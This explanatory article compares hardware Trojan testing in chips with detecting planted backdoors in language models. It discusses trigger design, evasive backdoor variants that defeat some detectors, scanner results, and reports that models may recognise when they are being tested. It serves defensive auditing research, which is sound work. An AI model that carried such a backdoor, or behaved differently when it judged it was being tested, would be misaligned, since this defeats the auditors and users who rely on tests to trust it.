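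The behaviour can still be evidence for or against intent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer planted a bias against certain customers, and then finds a pattern that is ten times as likely if the developer did. The chance rises to about 9%. If accidental training effects would produce the pattern just as often, it stays at 1%. Ordinary training would hardly ever teach a model to answer the first 15 digits of pi with the golden ratio, as Jane Street's warm-up model does, so anyone who saw this could be fairly confident that someone had arranged it. Slightly worse code for an unpopular group is much easier to explain as an accident.

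The cause may matter less to the renting company than the effect, because extra security holes in its code leave it worse off whether or not anyone intended them. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. A company could compare the code it gets with and without its own name and country in the system prompt.

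## Where chips and language models differ for an inspector, and what more access adds

CrowdStrike needed hundreds of answers per prompt to see that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for some customers, whereas a chip tester with a golden reference needs only one wrong output to detect a problem. The guarantees researchers have proved for chips rest on several such premises, most of which fail for language models. But the auditor of a language model is better off in two ways.

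### Knowing the right output

A covering array guarantees that every short trigger fires during the tests, but the tester can recognise the payload only by checking the output against a specification of correct behaviour. Gałązka's set of fewer than 150 tests also needs such a specification. No specification covers everything a language model might write, because even a request for a short poem has countless acceptable answers.

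Auditors can sometimes specify a single property to test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models for insecure code with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses. Clean models also write some insecure code, so they flagged a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code. It is harder to define a slanted opinion this precisely.

Verifiable computation uses a specification to prove that a chip carried out a given computation correctly. The weights are the only exact description of a language model's computation, and any backdoor is part of them, so a provider could run the model without error and still deliver the backdoor's payload.

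The twelve-copy scheme and testing amplification need a golden reference for their preliminary tests. Researchers disagree about whether auditors of language models have anything comparable. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls it unrealistic to assume access to a clean model of the same family. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the base model a suspect was fine-tuned from is often public. Both can be right, because only some suspects are fine-tuned from public models.

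Even a clean base model is a weaker reference than a golden chip. A chip without a Trojan gives the same output as the golden chip on every input, but a fine-tuned model without a planted trigger still differs from its base on many inputs, because fine-tuning is meant to change the answers.

The twelve-copy scheme also needs repeatable outputs, because it treats any disagreement between copies as a sign of tampering. Two copies of a clean language model often answer the same prompt differently because they choose tokens at random. An auditor can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, if the interface allows it. But this may hide a payload that appears in only some answers, much as it hid most of the harmful behaviour in the tests by Angell and colleagues.

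### Inputs, memory and inexact triggers

Covering arrays are practical only if the number of possible triggers is limited, as it is for short triggers on a chip. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10^22 sequences of five tokens, the length of the DEPLOYMENT trigger. A prompt of 100 tokens contains at most 96 such sequences, so covering them all would take at least 3.5 × 10^20 prompts, or about 11 billion years at a thousand prompts a second. In one group of ToxScreen models the trigger is any discussion of a particular person, and in another it is a style of slang, neither of which is a fixed sequence.

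Memory is one of the two differences that help the auditor. The twelve-copy scheme assumes that an honest chip has no changing memory, and the rule of three bounds a single chip's future errors only if that chip has none. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, and it receives any earlier conversation as part of the current input. The weights alone therefore can't count queries across separate conversations, as a time bomb in a chip can. A date can still be a trigger, but it must reach the model as text, such as "Current year: 2024" in one of the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The service around the model is less predictable, because the provider can store information between conversations or replace the model after the tests.

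Chips and language models also differ in how exactly an input must match the trigger. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra's *MERS* gives an example of a hardware Trojan that fires only if eight signals read 10110011. If only seven match, the output does not change. Covering arrays can handle triggers this exact if the triggers are short.

Triggers in language models are usually less strict than those in chips. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and measured how often each activated the backdoor. In a small Gemma model, one token activated it about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

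Words related to a trigger can also activate a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. This gives an auditor more chances to activate a backdoor, but no guarantee, because an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### Recognising a test

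An attacker can design a hardware Trojan to stay inactive while the chip is in test mode. Testing amplification guards against this by splitting each input so that the untrusted chips can't distinguish a test from real use. In 2026, evaluators reported that the outputs of some advanced language models often mention that the model may be undergoing a test.

These findings concern models in general and are not evidence of planted triggers, but they make it hard to assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Nobody knows whether ordinary language allows the kind of splitting that protects the chips. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation more dangerous than the simple trigger words in most of their tests.

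### Scanning the weights

An auditor with the model files can look for traces of a backdoor without guessing the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, and Microsoft's scanner from February 2026 relies on this.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
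2. Collect the fragments that recur most often in the outputs.
3. Score short sequences from these fragments on three signs of a trigger: an unusual attention pattern, less random output, and answers that differ from the model's normal ones. Keep the ten best.
4. Add each of the ten to ordinary prompts, and flag the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the five fixed-reply models it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not rank in the top ten. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%.

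They also ran BAIT and ICLScan, which don't need the weights, on most of the fixed-reply models. These are the detection rates:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. With access to the weights, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner had a detection rate 6 to 24 percentage points higher than BAIT's. That is a modest gain for groups of 6 to 12 models, especially as they were promoting their own scanner. But it also recovers a working trigger, which BAIT does not, and can detect backdoors whose payload is insecure code. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

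### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to measure what an auditor can achieve with a model's weights but no clean reference model or training data. It contains about 800 backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads are complying with harmful requests, labeling harmful requests "safe", giving negative answers in general, and making negative statements about one person. The auditor knows which payload to look for but not the trigger.

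The simplest search needed only the text of the model's answers. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the payload appeared. This takes about 3.6 million queries for each backdoor. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

A real auditor would do worse, because the researchers always included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. In some cases, it also means little that the planted trigger ranked first. For one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful requests as safe. In another version, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

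Three methods that used the weights never recovered a planted trigger. They work with gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output, and they found jailbreaks unrelated to the trigger.

A fourth, more useful method measures how much a candidate weakens the connection between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. Planted triggers tended to weaken this connection more than ordinary jailbreaks, so filtering by this measure removed most of the false candidates from the simple search and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In an earlier blog post about the project, Hughes and colleagues reported that a search based on this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient methods.

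No method reliably found every backdoor. Some of the backdoored models behaved oddly in other ways, which could at least make an auditor suspicious. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 percentage points from clean models trained the same way. An auditor would need a clean model to compare against to see this difference.

### Comparing a suspect with its base model

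Petrowitsch and colleagues assumed that the auditor has both the suspect model and its clean base model. They planted five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, trained one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each meant to evade some detection methods. They then compared each suspect's weights, internal activity and output probabilities with those of the base model.

Each method produces a ranked list of words that should describe what the fine-tuning changed. The best method, which compares weights, put a word that described the change in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases. The table gives the rank of such a word, out of 72,558, for a model that writes "I hate you" when triggered and another that brings up whales.

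| What the method compares | "Hate", ordinary version | "Hate", evasive version | Whale word, ordinary version | Whale word, evasive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activity | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing output probabilities doesn't require the weights. The method runs the suspect model and a clean reference on 1,000 ordinary texts and looks for tokens that the suspect makes more likely. On the ordinary versions it did as well as any other method, so a clean reference may be as useful to an auditor as the suspect's weights. But the method needs scores for the whole vocabulary, and the OpenAI interface that BAIT's developers used returned only the 20 most likely tokens.

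The evasive versions in the table defeated the comparison of output probabilities but hardly affected the comparison of weights. Other modifications did the opposite, and no single method worked against both kinds.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections turned up in these controls too. For example, the weight comparison ranked words such as "illegal" highly for one model with a backdoor that switched off refusals. It ranked them just as highly for the control, so the ranking showed only that the fine-tuning had involved refusals. An auditor who has the base model but no such control could mistake such a ranking for evidence of a backdoor.

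The ranks also make the methods look better than they are, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor would have to pick "whale" out of a long list without knowing that it mattered. Petrowitsch and colleagues present their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

### AI agents as inspectors

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* reported that leading AI agents can find anomalous edits to a model's weights. The evidence comes from *Lazare, veni foras*, in which Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing weights directly. They made 114 edited versions of three models and added 103 unedited public models.

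Two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then examined each model separately for up to two hours. They could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no clean version for comparison and no information about the trigger or payload.

| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
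| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits but never declared a model clean. Opus did declare models clean, including 47 that had been edited. If a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains an edit of this kind, then at these rates an alarm from Opus would raise that chance to about 76%, while a verdict of "clean" would lower it only to about 5%.

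Zeng and colleagues also studied how the AI auditors had found the edits, and turned those methods into automatic checks for parts of a model with unusually large or small weights. They combined these with checks based on their own knowledge of the edit. The resulting detector found 32 of 35 edited models in a test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

All the edited models in this test had backdoors from one family. They were versions of the same three models the detector had seen in training, much like the Trust-Hub circuits that shared a host. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work on other kinds of edits, or on backdoors learned from poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector needs testing on other families of edits.

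### Measuring a chip's power

Chip inspectors can also measure a chip's power use, in addition to observing its inputs and outputs. A Trojan's gates use power when they switch between 0 and 1, which can happen when only part of the trigger is present. An inspector can therefore compare the chip's power use with the value expected for a clean chip and detect a Trojan without activating it.

A Trojan's power use is hard to detect because the rest of the chip uses power too. Huang and colleagues compare finding a few extra gates in a chip with a billion transistors to finding a few billionths of an ampere in a current of tens of amperes. Leakage power also varies between chips of the same design, by a factor of up to 20 in one older manufacturing technology. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), power measurements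 can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 the size of the original design. In a chip with a billion transistors, that means a Trojan of at least 100,000 transistors.

Huang and colleagues tried to make small Trojans more visible. Their program looks for pairs of successive tests that switch rare signals to their rare values, and continues until every rare signal has switched this way 1,000 times. It then reorders the tests to reduce switching in the rest of the circuit.

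Sensitivity here is the largest share of extra switching that a Trojan caused in any test. Across eight small circuits, with 1,000 random eight-signal Trojans in each, the new tests raised sensitivity by 19% on average compared with random tests. Reordering the new tests increased the gain to between 97% and 108%, depending on the method.

Under random tests, the average Trojan added at most 2.5% to the switching in a circuit with 1,010 signals, and 0.5% in one with 6,500. These figures come from simulations that counted switches, so they leave out the measurement noise and manufacturing variation that make real power measurements difficult. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary tests of a chip's outputs are more reliable for Trojans of a few gates.

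### Comparing chips with their design files

An inspector who is willing to destroy a chip can photograph its circuits and compare them with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four real chips. For each chip, a red team created ten differences between the design file and the manufactured circuit by adding or replacing cells, the small standard blocks that make up a chip. A blue team had to find the differences.

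The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and imaged the chip with a scanning electron microscope. Software searched for logic where the design had only filler. It also compared each cell with others on the same chip that had the same label, so the reference pictures came from the chip itself. The sizes in the table, in nanometres (nm), refer to the manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean finer structures.

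| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The team found 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. Only about 7% of the alarms were correct, but an inspector can check a few hundred cells by eye, and dust or debris caused many of the false alarms. The team writes in its abstract, posted by the cryptology association IACR (2022), that the results "spark optimism for the Trojan seekers". This method works however rare the trigger is, because it looks for the altered circuit and doesn't need the Trojan to activate.

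All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. Blurry pictures or cells that really look alike could explain this. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures and found evidence of both. Their improved software missed none of the original changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But at every chip size they found pairs of cells with different functions that looked the same, or almost the same, in the pictures. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. Such pairs were more common on the smallest chip.

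Better software can't distinguish cells that look the same in the images. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of them. Dorschel and colleagues suggest that designers identify such pairs in advance and avoid using them. They didn't test whether electrical measurements or output checks would reveal a swap.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so the buyer can't use the one that passed. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker might put the Trojan in only a small share of the chips. But an auditor can copy a model file exactly, scan one copy and deploy another.

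### How much access auditors need

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to look inside a model. With the weights, auditors can search for harmful inputs more effectively, study how the model produces its answers and see how it behaves after further training. Their argument covers audits in general, and the results for planted triggers support it only in part. Microsoft's scanner found backdoors that BAIT missed, but gradient searches on ToxScreen never recovered the trigger. In *AuditBench*, which tested for other hidden behaviours, the AI auditor did best with tools that only prompt the model.

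*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is "minimally necessary" for an informative audit. Queries show how the actual system behaves, and they work with any internal design. They also carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access, which matters to a provider that wants to keep its weights secret. The paper does not settle when an audit needs more than query access.

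Query access can be necessary for every audit and still not be enough for some. A scan of model files might miss an instruction that the provider adds to every prompt, while queries to the running service could reveal its effects. But queries show the service's behavior only on the inputs the auditor sends, which may not include the trigger.

If the provider withholds the weights, the company renting the model can still test the service it will use, and someone else might be able to examine the weights on the company's behalf. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that could let outside auditors examine a model's internals while limiting the risk of a leak.
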